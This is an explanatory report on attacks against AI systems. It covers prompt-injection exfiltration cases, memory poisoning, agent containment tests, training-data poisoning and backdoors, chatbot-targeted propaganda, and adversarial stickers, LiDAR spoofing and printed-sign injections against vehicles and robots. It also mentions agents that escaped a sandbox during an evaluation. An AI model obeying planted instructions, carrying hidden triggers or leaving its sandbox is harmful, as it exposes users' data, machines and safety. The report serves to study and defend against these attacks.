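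Willison lists 14 earlier cases in which researchers found ways to steal data through AI products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. The developers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, but the models could still treat data as instructions. Users who connect tools from different suppliers don't have this protection, because no single company is responsible for the combination.

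### A hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts

Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, published a second example in September 2026. ChatGPT runs code in a container, a closed-off environment that belongs to one user's session. OpenAI gave these containers no direct internet access, and they could fetch software packages only from an internal OpenAI service.

The containers could also attach notes to items in that service, and every other container could read them. Check Point called the result a "shared clipboard" between accounts that OpenAI meant to keep apart, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. If data was too long for one note, the researchers split it across several and reassembled it on the other side.

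The attacker still had to get an instruction into the victim's session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways this could happen: the victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that already contained one, or use a customised version of ChatGPT with the instruction in its settings. When the victim then asked an ordinary question, ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, collected the attacker's command from the shared notes, carried it out with the victim's permissions and left the result for the attacker to pick up.

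In Check Point's demonstration, the attacker obtained email from the victim's Gmail account. TechRadar points out that the loss would have varied with the victim's settings. The attacker could obtain at least what the victim had typed in the conversation, plus data from each connected service, such as Google Drive or Microsoft Teams.

The attack was a proof of concept, and the published accounts name no real victims. OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the internal service involved, and the channel had closed before Check Point finished its report.

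The lack of known victims is somewhat less reassuring than for a conventional break-in, because victims of these attacks have so little to notice. *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (medianet, 2026) reports that the only sign in the ChatGPT case was a label beside the answer, which appeared in the log after ChatGPT had already read the mail. In ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration by the security company Radware, a malicious email made ChatGPT's research agent send out data from a Gmail inbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request left from OpenAI's servers, so a company watching its own computers and network might have had no record of it. OpenAI fixed that flaw too, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

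### What automation adds

An AI office assistant usually has no more access than the employee it works for, so hijacking it may expose no more than stealing the employee's password would. Automation mainly changes how much work the theft takes and how likely someone is to interrupt it. A thief with a password has to log in and search through years of mail, whereas in EchoLeak, Copilot did the searching and selected the most sensitive material.

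An agent's speed also leaves its owner less time to react. Summer Yue caught the OpenClaw agent while it was deleting her email, but the owner of an agent that works overnight would not find out until morning.

Long sequences of actions also make an attack harder to recognise. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that redirect a legitimate task through steps that each look valid but together do harm. For example, an assistant might look up a supplier, open the contract, update the supplier's bank details and schedule a payment. Each step is a normal office task, so a safeguard that checks actions one at a time could approve them all.

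Often, nobody checks an agent's steps. Willison notes that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on three of its subscription plans. This mode lets its coding agent, Claude Code, continue without asking the user about each step. According to Hulea's *Eight JFrog Artifactory zero-days, found by AI models that escaped their sandbox*, OpenAI's agents reached outside systems during a security evaluation in the same year, with no attacker involved. This was not malicious targeting, because no person had directed the agents against those systems.

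Requiring approval helps only if people read what they approve. Suppose an assistant asks for permission 60 times each working day, and one request a month is malicious. The employee would approve about 1,300 harmless requests for each one they needed to refuse. They would probably stop reading the requests within a week. If the assistant asked only before writing to a new outside address, which might happen three times a day, there would be about 65 harmless requests for each malicious one. Meta acknowledges that a user "blindly confirming" a warning can defeat a design that follows its rule.

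### Instructions that outlast a session

A model does not change when somebody uses it. An agent can remember that an employee prefers morning meetings because the software around the model saves a note and adds it to later prompts. An attacker can poison the agent's memory by getting a false note saved.

The United Nations University (UNU) describes how researchers used a web page with hidden instructions to tamper with the memory of Microsoft's Copilot. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Copilot also saved the attacker's directions to its memory, which carries over between sessions. An attacker could similarly plant a note in the office assistant's memory that invoices from a certain supplier are always urgent and need no second check. The note could have no effect for weeks, until such an invoice arrived.

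Truong-Le and colleagues examined 34 attacks on memory or stored documents, and 31 took effect only when the agent later retrieved the planted text. Testers who show an agent a malicious page and check what it does next would miss most of these attacks. Cleaning up is also harder than after an ordinary malicious email, because somebody has to find the false note among many real ones and work out which past decisions it influenced.

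Memory also weakens the Rule of Two, which counts an agent's properties within one session and relies on each new session starting fresh. Suppose an assistant browses the web on Monday with no access to private data, then works on the payroll on Tuesday with web access switched off but email switched on. Each session satisfies the rule. But if Monday's browsing left a note in the assistant's memory, Tuesday's session contains a stranger's text, private data and a way to send that data out. To follow the rule properly, the owner would have to treat memories from Monday as untrusted.

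### A test of four agents

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues tested how well the software around the model contains such attacks. They installed four popular open-source agents, mostly with the recommended default settings, and tried 16 attacks on each. Some attacks came through a malicious skill, an add-on that teaches an agent a new task, and the others came from a person who could send the agent messages. The researchers monitored each computer directly instead of relying on the agent's account of its actions, and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three tries.

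| Agent | Main design aim | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | Runs OpenClaw inside a protective wrapper | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Nanobot | Small, simple code | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| IronClaw | Security | 7 | 5 | 4 |

None of the agents stopped every attack. Two attacks worked on all four: reading data from another user's session, and making the agent send messages to people it had no reason to contact. The attacks varied a lot in severity, so the totals are a poor measure of how much damage each agent would allow. Overwriting the agent's own code could give an attacker control of the whole computer, while fetching an arbitrary web page does no harm by itself. The totals also don't measure how often criminals attempt these attacks.

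The results still support the argument for restricting agents from outside. Five of the attacks targeted the computer the agent ran on, for instance by looking for stored passwords. All five worked on OpenClaw, which does not isolate its tools from the rest of the computer by default. Nanobot, with isolation switched on, blocked all five, while IronClaw and NemoClaw each blocked four and missed one because of small mistakes. Changing the model made little difference. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the IronClaw tests with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most of the attacks still worked, although some needed rewording.

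Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system such as Windows or Linux, which has to run untrusted programs and keeps them away from the code that controls access to files. In all four agents, however, that code ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text, so an attacker who compromised one could also get past the other. Engineers have known for decades how to separate the two. Four attacks did not apply to IronClaw, partly because it lacked the features they exploited.

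### What 284 published attacks can tell us

Four agents are a small sample. Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed the wider literature up to July 2026 and found 284 distinct attacks in the 98 sources they kept from 186 candidates. The largest group, with 70 attacks, manipulates an agent's tools or the descriptions it uses to choose them. Prompt injection in the narrower sense accounts for 57.

Truong-Le and colleagues warn that these counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how common or severe the attacks are in the real world. Researchers may publish dozens of papers on a new type of tool before any criminal tries to exploit it. The total also depends on judgement. Two people listed the attacks separately, and only 164 of their 367 different entries were on both lists. The final figure of 284 came from reconciling the two lists.

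The review found 660 cases in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack, but in 382 nobody had tested whether the safeguard worked. Researchers had tested the other 278, and rated the safeguard as strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139. They have paid the least attention to what happens after an attack succeeds. Most of the 452 safeguards are meant to prevent or detect attacks, while only 48 are meant to contain the damage, 14 to repair an agent's corrupted state and 2 to help with recovery.

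OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, moved "excessive agency" from sixth to third in its 2026 list for applications built on language models. The term covers agents with more tools, permissions or independence than their task requires. Developers can use the ranking to help decide which problems to deal with first, but not to estimate how often attacks occur.

### How far narrow permissions solve the problem

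The best argument for narrow permissions is that they work however the model behaves. If an assistant has no access to payroll data, no email can make it leak that data. Owners can also restrict permissions without waiting for a better model. eSecurity Planet advises ChatGPT users to disconnect services they don't need and to turn on the "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app takes an action.

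However, the limits have to cover every route an attacker could use. OpenAI had cut its containers off from the internet and Microsoft had given Copilot no way to send mail, but researchers still got data out of both. Pirch and colleagues recommend applying the same restrictions to web browsing, email, messaging and all other channels, because an attacker who finds one blocked will try another. Of the four agents they tested, only NemoClaw filtered network traffic this broadly, but it still sent unauthorised messages.

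Even when an agent has narrow permissions, an attacker can misuse whatever access remains. A hijacked assistant that can only read and summarise can still omit an urgent contract deadline from its summary. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't prevent false information in an agent's answers, which it considers a less serious outcome. That is usually true, but missing the deadline on its largest contract could seriously harm a company.

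These defenses limit what the assistant can do. *EchoLeak* reports that Microsoft's fixes included an option to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's work, which restores a boundary but may also exclude information the employee needs. People buy agents to save work, and each action they have to approve reduces that saving. Meta expects that some of the most sought-after uses will not fit its rule, such as agents that run in the background, where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. It is researching whether other AI agents could supervise them instead. Those supervisors would also have to judge material that an attacker may have written, so they could be manipulated in the same way.

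## Tampering with the data a model learns from or looks up

The attacks described so far reach a model while it is working. An attacker can also act earlier, by publishing text that a developer later collects for training or pages that a chatbot later finds when it searches the web. A filter that looks for planted instructions offers little protection against this, because the attacker's text may have shaped the model months before, or may contain no instructions and read like an ordinary news article.

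### How web pages become training data

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies large parts of the web and publishes the copies. Developers extract the readable text from each page, then run filters that discard duplicates, unwanted languages and poor writing. The remaining text is far more than any team of people could read.

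Strangers can alter training data without breaking into anything. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two cheap ways to do it. The first exploited large image collections distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, which left each developer to download the pictures separately. Some of the domain names had expired, so anyone could buy them and put different pictures at those addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in either of two collections with more than 400 million entries. In a private test, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures and made the resulting model misidentify a chosen image 60% of the time.

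The second exploited Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on snapshots of the site. An attacker could predict when the snapshot software would reach a given article and make a false edit just before then. The edit would stay in the snapshot permanently, even after a volunteer corrected the live page.

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they studied, and six adopted a check that compares each downloaded file with a digital fingerprint of the original. However, three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no such check.

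Since then, researchers have moved on to ordinary web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted under an article would end up in a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the filters:

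**0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%**

That is about one page in 750, twice Wikipedia's share of the same training collection. Planted advertisements would fail because the extracted text doesn't include them. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites and tested only one set of filters, so the rate for a commercial developer could be quite different.

### How a trigger becomes linked to a behaviour

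A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose an attacker publishes 250 pages that each begin with normal prose, followed by the made-up word "velmarok" and then a long run of random words. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next word more likely, and the words after "velmarok" are always random. The word appears nowhere else, so no other page trains the model to continue it differently. The trained model produces gibberish when a prompt contains "velmarok" and behaves normally otherwise. Testers who don't know the word are very unlikely to discover the backdoor.

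In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor of this kind. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and generally gave larger models proportionally more text. At every size, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor and 250 were enough. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

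The pattern also held in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, Souly and colleagues poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that the model complied with them when the trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

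### Why a fixed number matters

Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. If so, larger training sets would protect models, because the attacker would have to write more text to poison them. The table compares the two assumptions, using the average length of the poisoned documents in the study. The last row is a hypothetical example.

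| Training text | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Documents needed if the number is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (smallest model) | about 7,000 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens (largest model) | about 155,000 | 250 |
| 15 trillion tokens | about 9 million | 250, if the pattern continues |

If an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, a larger training set gives no extra protection, and it includes more pages that strangers can write on. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a training set. If the attacker skipped pages without comment sections, about 6,300 successful comments would be enough, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

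In its summary of the study, Anthropic offers a less alarming interpretation. It argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the training set at all, rather than the number of documents needed, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Anthropic also considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the documents before the developer inspects the data and tests the model. An attacker using prompt injection can study the finished product first.

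Making a model produce gibberish, as the study did, is far from making it cause serious harm. Souly and colleagues did not give their poisoned models the realistic later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor gradually weakened. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

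### From gibberish to harmful commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The poisoned text was meant to plant a backdoor that would make the agent run a command giving an attacker control of the user's machine.

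One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily occur in that company's own requests. Each agent had 32 tries at every test request with such a path. The largest agent issued the harmful command at least once on 92.7% of these requests, the middle one on 51.9%, and the smallest on 13.1%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did about as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tasks.

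The most effective poisoned documents stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in the style of technical documentation. Documents that showed sample conversations with the harmful reply worked far less well, with a success rate of 3.2% for the largest agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a pattern of response but leaves a false "fact" uncorrected. The more effective documents are also harder to filter out because they read like ordinary prose.

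But the 92.7% result required roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500, with a rare string of symbols as the trigger. The largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests, compared with 20.0% in the matching run with the full set. They did not test the file-path trigger with so few documents. It is therefore still unknown whether a few hundred pages could plant a reliable and harmful behaviour in a leading model.

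Later training was much better at removing planted opinions than backdoors. Graf and colleagues poisoned models with claims that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, their largest model preferred the planted company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After later training on clean data, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models kept less of the planted preference, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. One possible reason is that a preference affects ordinary answers, which later training changes, while a backdoor depends on a trigger that clean examples never contain.

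### Pages written for chatbots to find

If a chatbot can search the web, a new page can influence its answers as soon as the search finds it, so an attacker doesn't have to wait for the model's next round of training. The attacker also doesn't have to hide a command in the page, because a false story that appears to come from a credible source is enough.

The best-known attempt to tamper with the data chatbots learn from or look up is the Pravda network, which has no connection with the Russian newspaper. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it consisted of about 150 sites that republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Meduza (2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, argue in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian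 networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that the network probably aimed to influence chatbots more than human readers, a tactic the organization calls "LLM grooming".

The network's effect is much less clear than its apparent aim. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard did not publish its full list of questions, used obscure questions designed to get past safeguards, and counted some answers as repeating the claims even though they flagged them as disinformation. In their own test, chatbots repeated the claims far less often.

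Three more tests followed in 2026. Demos, a British think tank, asked about stories from a sanctioned foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* and InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) report the results. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* covers an investigation by the German broadcaster NDR. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the most recent test, focused on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover.

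| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | Claims spread by the Pravda network, put to ten chatbots | 33% of answers repeated the claims |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 questions about Kremlin claims, put repeatedly to four chatbots | 5% of 416 answers supported the claims, and 8% cited Pravda sites |
| Demos, 2026 | 50 stories from the sanctioned foundation, put to five models | 16.6% of about 3,000 answers used the material in ways that could spread it |
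| NDR, 2026 | 30 queries | Chatbots cited the Pravda network in 2 |
| GDI, 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage, put to two models | 70% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 71% (Mistral Large) of answers repeated the claims |

The choice of questions probably explains much of this variation. For example, GDI asked about the capture of a Ukrainian village, which it said had not happened and had been reported only by Russian sources. Answers that repeated a claim also did not always endorse it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all its answers). Demos's figure may not reflect what the public sees. OpenAI said the model Demos tested was no longer in use and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT.

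Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published almost nothing, and not to successful grooming. Nearly all the citations in their test came in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, and only 4 of the 34 answers that cited the network used it to support a false claim. This is good evidence that the network has not shifted chatbots' answers in general, although the test was small and entirely in English. It is weaker evidence against manipulation, since a propagandist who fills a void with false stories manipulates the answers given to anyone who asks about that topic. Alyukov and colleagues also note that some voids may be artificial.

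None of these tests shows that the articles changed any model's weights. When an answer links to a Pravda page, the link most likely came from the search.

Few people seem to follow such links. 24tv.ua's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to sanctioned or pro-Kremlin sites in the last quarter of 2025, while RT, a state broadcaster, received hundreds of millions of visits from other sources. But this count leaves out people who read the chatbot's answer without clicking.

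Companies also want chatbots to mention them, so firms now sell "generative engine optimisation", which means adapting a client's web pages to make AI models draw on them more often. Carl Miller, who worked on the Demos study, worries that these firms are quickly developing techniques that hostile governments could also use, though he does not accuse the firms themselves of waging information war.

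### Comparison with search spam and altered code

Spammers have tried to push their pages up search rankings for as long as search engines have existed, and writing pages for chatbots continues this practice. Search results show who published each page, but a chatbot may combine several pages into one answer and state a propagandist's claim in its own words, as Mistral often did in GDI's test.

In both cases, the operator can stop using a bad site without retraining anything, but this may not keep the site's claims out of answers. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers that drew on them fell from 30 of 34 to 1. The answers agreed with the false claims about as often as before, though the sample was too small to detect a modest change. The claims may have reached Claude through other pages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs,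 and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that users of X add to posts. Wikipedia is also a common source of training data, so a false story there could influence a model both through its training data and through its searches.

Poisoned training data is harder to deal with than tampered source code. If someone slips a malicious line into a program, the project's records normally show which line changed, when, and from whose account. Programmers can restore the earlier version and send out an update, although a malicious package may already have reached many customers. A trained model has no such line to delete, because each training example slightly changes a huge number of weights that also produce the model's useful behaviour. Deleting the poisoned documents does not change a model that has already learned from them. Graf and colleagues warn that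 the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch.

Researchers are looking for a remedy that takes fewer resources. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tests whether removing known backdoors from a model can also remove ones whose triggers nobody knows. For the study, researchers planted eight backdoors in open models and then trained the models to stop responding to the triggers.

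### Defences and confirmed cases

Developers already filter their data heavily, but mostly for quality. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested judge whole documents, so a planted comment can get through as part of a well-written article. The researchers suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to spot new insertions. They also tested having a model rewrite the training text, as some developers do. Rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted opinions.

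Developers can also exclude sources they distrust. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers left out the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions. They knew of no earlier language model with this kind of propaganda filter. A blocklist works only against publishers already identified, and would not stop an anonymous comment on a respectable site.

Hu and colleagues recommend checking each of an agent's actions before it runs, because a backdoored agent still has to issue a harmful command to do damage. Isolating agents and limiting their permissions therefore help against poisoned models as well as planted instructions. These measures help less when poisoning corrupts an answer, because the harm then comes from the user believing it.

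Confirmed malicious cases are scarce. Carlini and colleagues searched two image collections for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain trick, and the only suspicious domain they found belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. Souly, Graf, Hu and their colleagues created all the poisoned text in their studies themselves. The Pravda network is a real campaign, but the evidence for its influence concerns what chatbots look up rather than what their models learned.

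This lack of cases is only moderately reassuring. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues built passed ordinary tests, so a real backdoor could go unnoticed until someone triggered it. But attackers have reasons to prefer other methods. Someone who poisons web pages may wait months without knowing whether any developer will collect the pages, which model will learn from them, or whether the backdoor will survive later training, whereas a malicious email to an AI assistant can work the same day.

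## Deceiving the sensors of driverless cars and other machines

A driverless car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Trained models use the readings to identify what is around the car, such as a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, and software uses the results to decide when to steer and brake. Anyone at the roadside can put something in front of the sensors, so an attacker may not need access to the car's computers.

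### How a small change fools a model

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misreads it. Suppose a model receives a picture *x* whose correct label is *y*. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes the model's error as large as possible without altering any pixel by more than a small limit ε:

**choose δ to maximise error(model(x + δ), y), with |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel**

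A simple linear model shows why a tiny limit can be enough. The model multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and labels the picture a stop sign if the total is above zero. Say the picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the weights, some positive and some negative, have an average size of 0.01. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Nobody would notice a change of 1% in brightness, but all the changes push the score in the same direction, so it falls by

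**10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1**

A stop sign that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the model no longer recognises it. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the score by only about 0.01, because most of the changes would cancel out. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

The models in cars have many layers, so no pixel has a single fixed weight. But an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the model's error, and adjust all the pixels accordingly. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) names two standard methods. FGSM makes the adjustment in one step, and PGD repeats it in smaller steps. An attacker without a copy can develop the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning it also works on the target.

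### Stickers on signs and roads

An attacker at the roadside can't edit the camera's pixels, so they have to print an alteration that works from different distances and angles and in different light. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues designed stickers that met these conditions. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes how their method could make a model read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Eykholt's team tested sign-recognition models, not a commercial car.

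Other researchers have deceived whole cars. According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, a team at the Chinese company Tencent used inconspicuous stickers on the road to make a Tesla's Autopilot steer into the oncoming lane. Researchers at the security company McAfee put stickers on speed-limit signs and got a car to accelerate to 85 miles an hour in a 35-mile-an-hour zone. Both demonstrations targeted driver-assistance features, which rely on a person to take over when something goes wrong.

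Comiter's 2019 report for the Belfer Center predicted that a terrorist with $1.50 worth of tape could cripple a city's transport by altering stop signs at the largest junctions. This would require the same kind of alteration to fool many kinds of car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether it could on four production cars from 2023 and 2024. They rebuilt three published attacks for hiding stop signs and speed-limit signs, developed each on two public models, and drove the cars towards the altered signs at 5 miles an hour. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign.

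The attacks never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. They worked in all three runs of the other two, which both targeted the same car's recognition of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred between models. Wang and colleagues did not test whether any car would fail to brake.

The researchers suspect that the cars' memory is one reason for the low rate. Three of the four cars stored a sign's type and position until they had passed it, even when the researchers showed the sign for one second and then hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the sticker has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it has only a 35% chance of working at all ten (0.9^10). Making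 a car detect a sign that doesn't exist is easier. A fake with only a 10% chance of working at each moment would have a 65% chance of working at least once in ten. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack, while the car that failed had it.

Some newer driving models plan a path directly from sensor data. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a printed-patch attack raised one such model's rate of dangerous near-collisions from 4.9% to 22.8%. The test used recorded drives, not a vehicle. Results like this can exaggerate the danger, because a complete car also tracks objects over time and checks its plans. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites earlier work in which attacks made a model miss objects more than 70% of the time but did not affect a full driving system.

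### False laser readings

LiDAR attacks can hide a real object from a car or make the car detect one that isn't there. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues) describes a roadside device that tracks a car from 110 metres away and fires laser pulses into its LiDAR. In one test, a car with a LiDAR on its roof approached a pedestrian at 60 km/h. The attack hid the pedestrian from the detection model at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is its braking distance at that speed. A person was driving, so the test did not show how a driverless car would respond.

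Sato and colleagues then attacked a small self-driving vehicle that ran Autoware, an open-source driving program. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped for an inflatable mock car, but under attack it drove into the mock car at 5 km/h. In another run, false readings of a wall made it stop on an empty road. The experiment tested a whole vehicle, although a slow one with an older type of LiDAR.

Many newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats the false wall, and some also check that returning pulses are their own. An improved attack on one sensor with this check hid the pedestrian at long range but lost its effect at closer range. Between 20 and 30 metres it succeeded about half the time, but at that distance the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without the attack. Sato and colleagues did not test a commercial robotaxi, and they note that companies such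 as Waymo may have their own defences.

Deceiving a sensor also doesn't necessarily lead to a crash. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, lists the conditions that would have to hold. For example, an attacker can hide an obstacle until the car hits it only if the false readings persist and the car gives LiDAR priority over its other sensors. If the cameras still detect the obstacle, the car may brake.

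Some attacks target a car's estimate of its own position, which it calculates by matching LiDAR readings to a map. In experiments with ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) shifted this estimate by more than 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made a similar attack work in cities and indoors, where conventional ones often fail. It also found that a vehicle can detect the deception by comparing its LiDAR position estimate with motion-sensor data.

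Lasers that track a moving car are expensive, but *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) produced false sensor readings with ordinary flat mirrors. It confirmed the effect in physical experiments and used Autoware and a driving simulator to study the consequences for a car.

### Signs that a machine takes as commands

Researchers have also begun to let language models that can interpret pictures make decisions for robots and vehicles, which exposes these machines to prompt injection through printed signs. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested a small robot car with another vehicle blocking its path, so the right command was to stop. They used software to search for the wording and colours most likely to make the model choose "proceed", then printed the signs and photographed them with the robot's camera. The table gives the share of photographs for which each model wrongly chose to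 proceed.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the vehicle ahead | Sign beside the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

In one case, GPT-4o's explanation included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but also gave the sign as evidence that it was safe. These figures measure the model's commands, not crashes. Burbano and colleagues also tested a simulated drone, which always landed on a clear roof when there was no sign. When they put a "Safe to land" sign on a roof covered in debris, the drone chose that roof in 92% of runs.

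In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), text placed one to five metres from a test vehicle misled the models more than 80% of the time, though longer distances required larger letters. The same weakness affects other machines. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested the kind of model used in wearable assistants. Misleading text in a scene could cause the model to direct someone away from the exit. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) cites attacks that use false but plausible warnings to keep a robot stopped.

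Burbano and colleagues point out that a vehicle can't ignore written instructions, because a road worker may need to direct it with a sign. On a public street, the vehicle also has no list of people whose signs it should obey. The recruiter's model has a similar problem, because it has to interpret a CV to score it.

### What people have done to robotaxis

The reported attacks on robotaxis in service have been much cruder. In 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel stopped driverless cars in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their hoods. Futurism's *End of the Road* explains that the cars treated the cones as obstacles. The group said "anyone can do it" in a video quoted by Fortune (2023).

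In July 2025, Riley Walz gathered 50 people who each ordered a Waymo to the same dead-end street in San Francisco and then didn't get in. Each paid a $5 no-show fee, so the prank cost about $250, according to SFist's *50 Waymos sent to dead end SF street in pranksters DDoS attack* (2025). In response, Waymo disabled rides there until the next morning, as Hong (2026) reports in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*.

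Other attacks were violent. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man who punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes with three passengers inside. The car wouldn't move while he stood so close, and it drove away once he stepped back. People set fire to several Waymos during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. In July 2026, a man there climbed onto a Waymo and tore out parts while traffic stopped around him, according to International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo*.

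None of these people needed to know how an AI model works. Fire destroys any car, and the bulk booking used Waymo's ordinary app. The cones and the blocking did exploit the cars' software, but only by making the cars stop when something was too close, a behavior anyone can observe. Waymo can't easily remove that behavior, because it also protects pedestrians.

More sophisticated attacks may have gone unreported. Based on conversations with engineers, Andrew Lohn of CSET believes that attackers have already deceived commercial AI systems and that companies are reluctant to discuss it, but he gives no specific cases.

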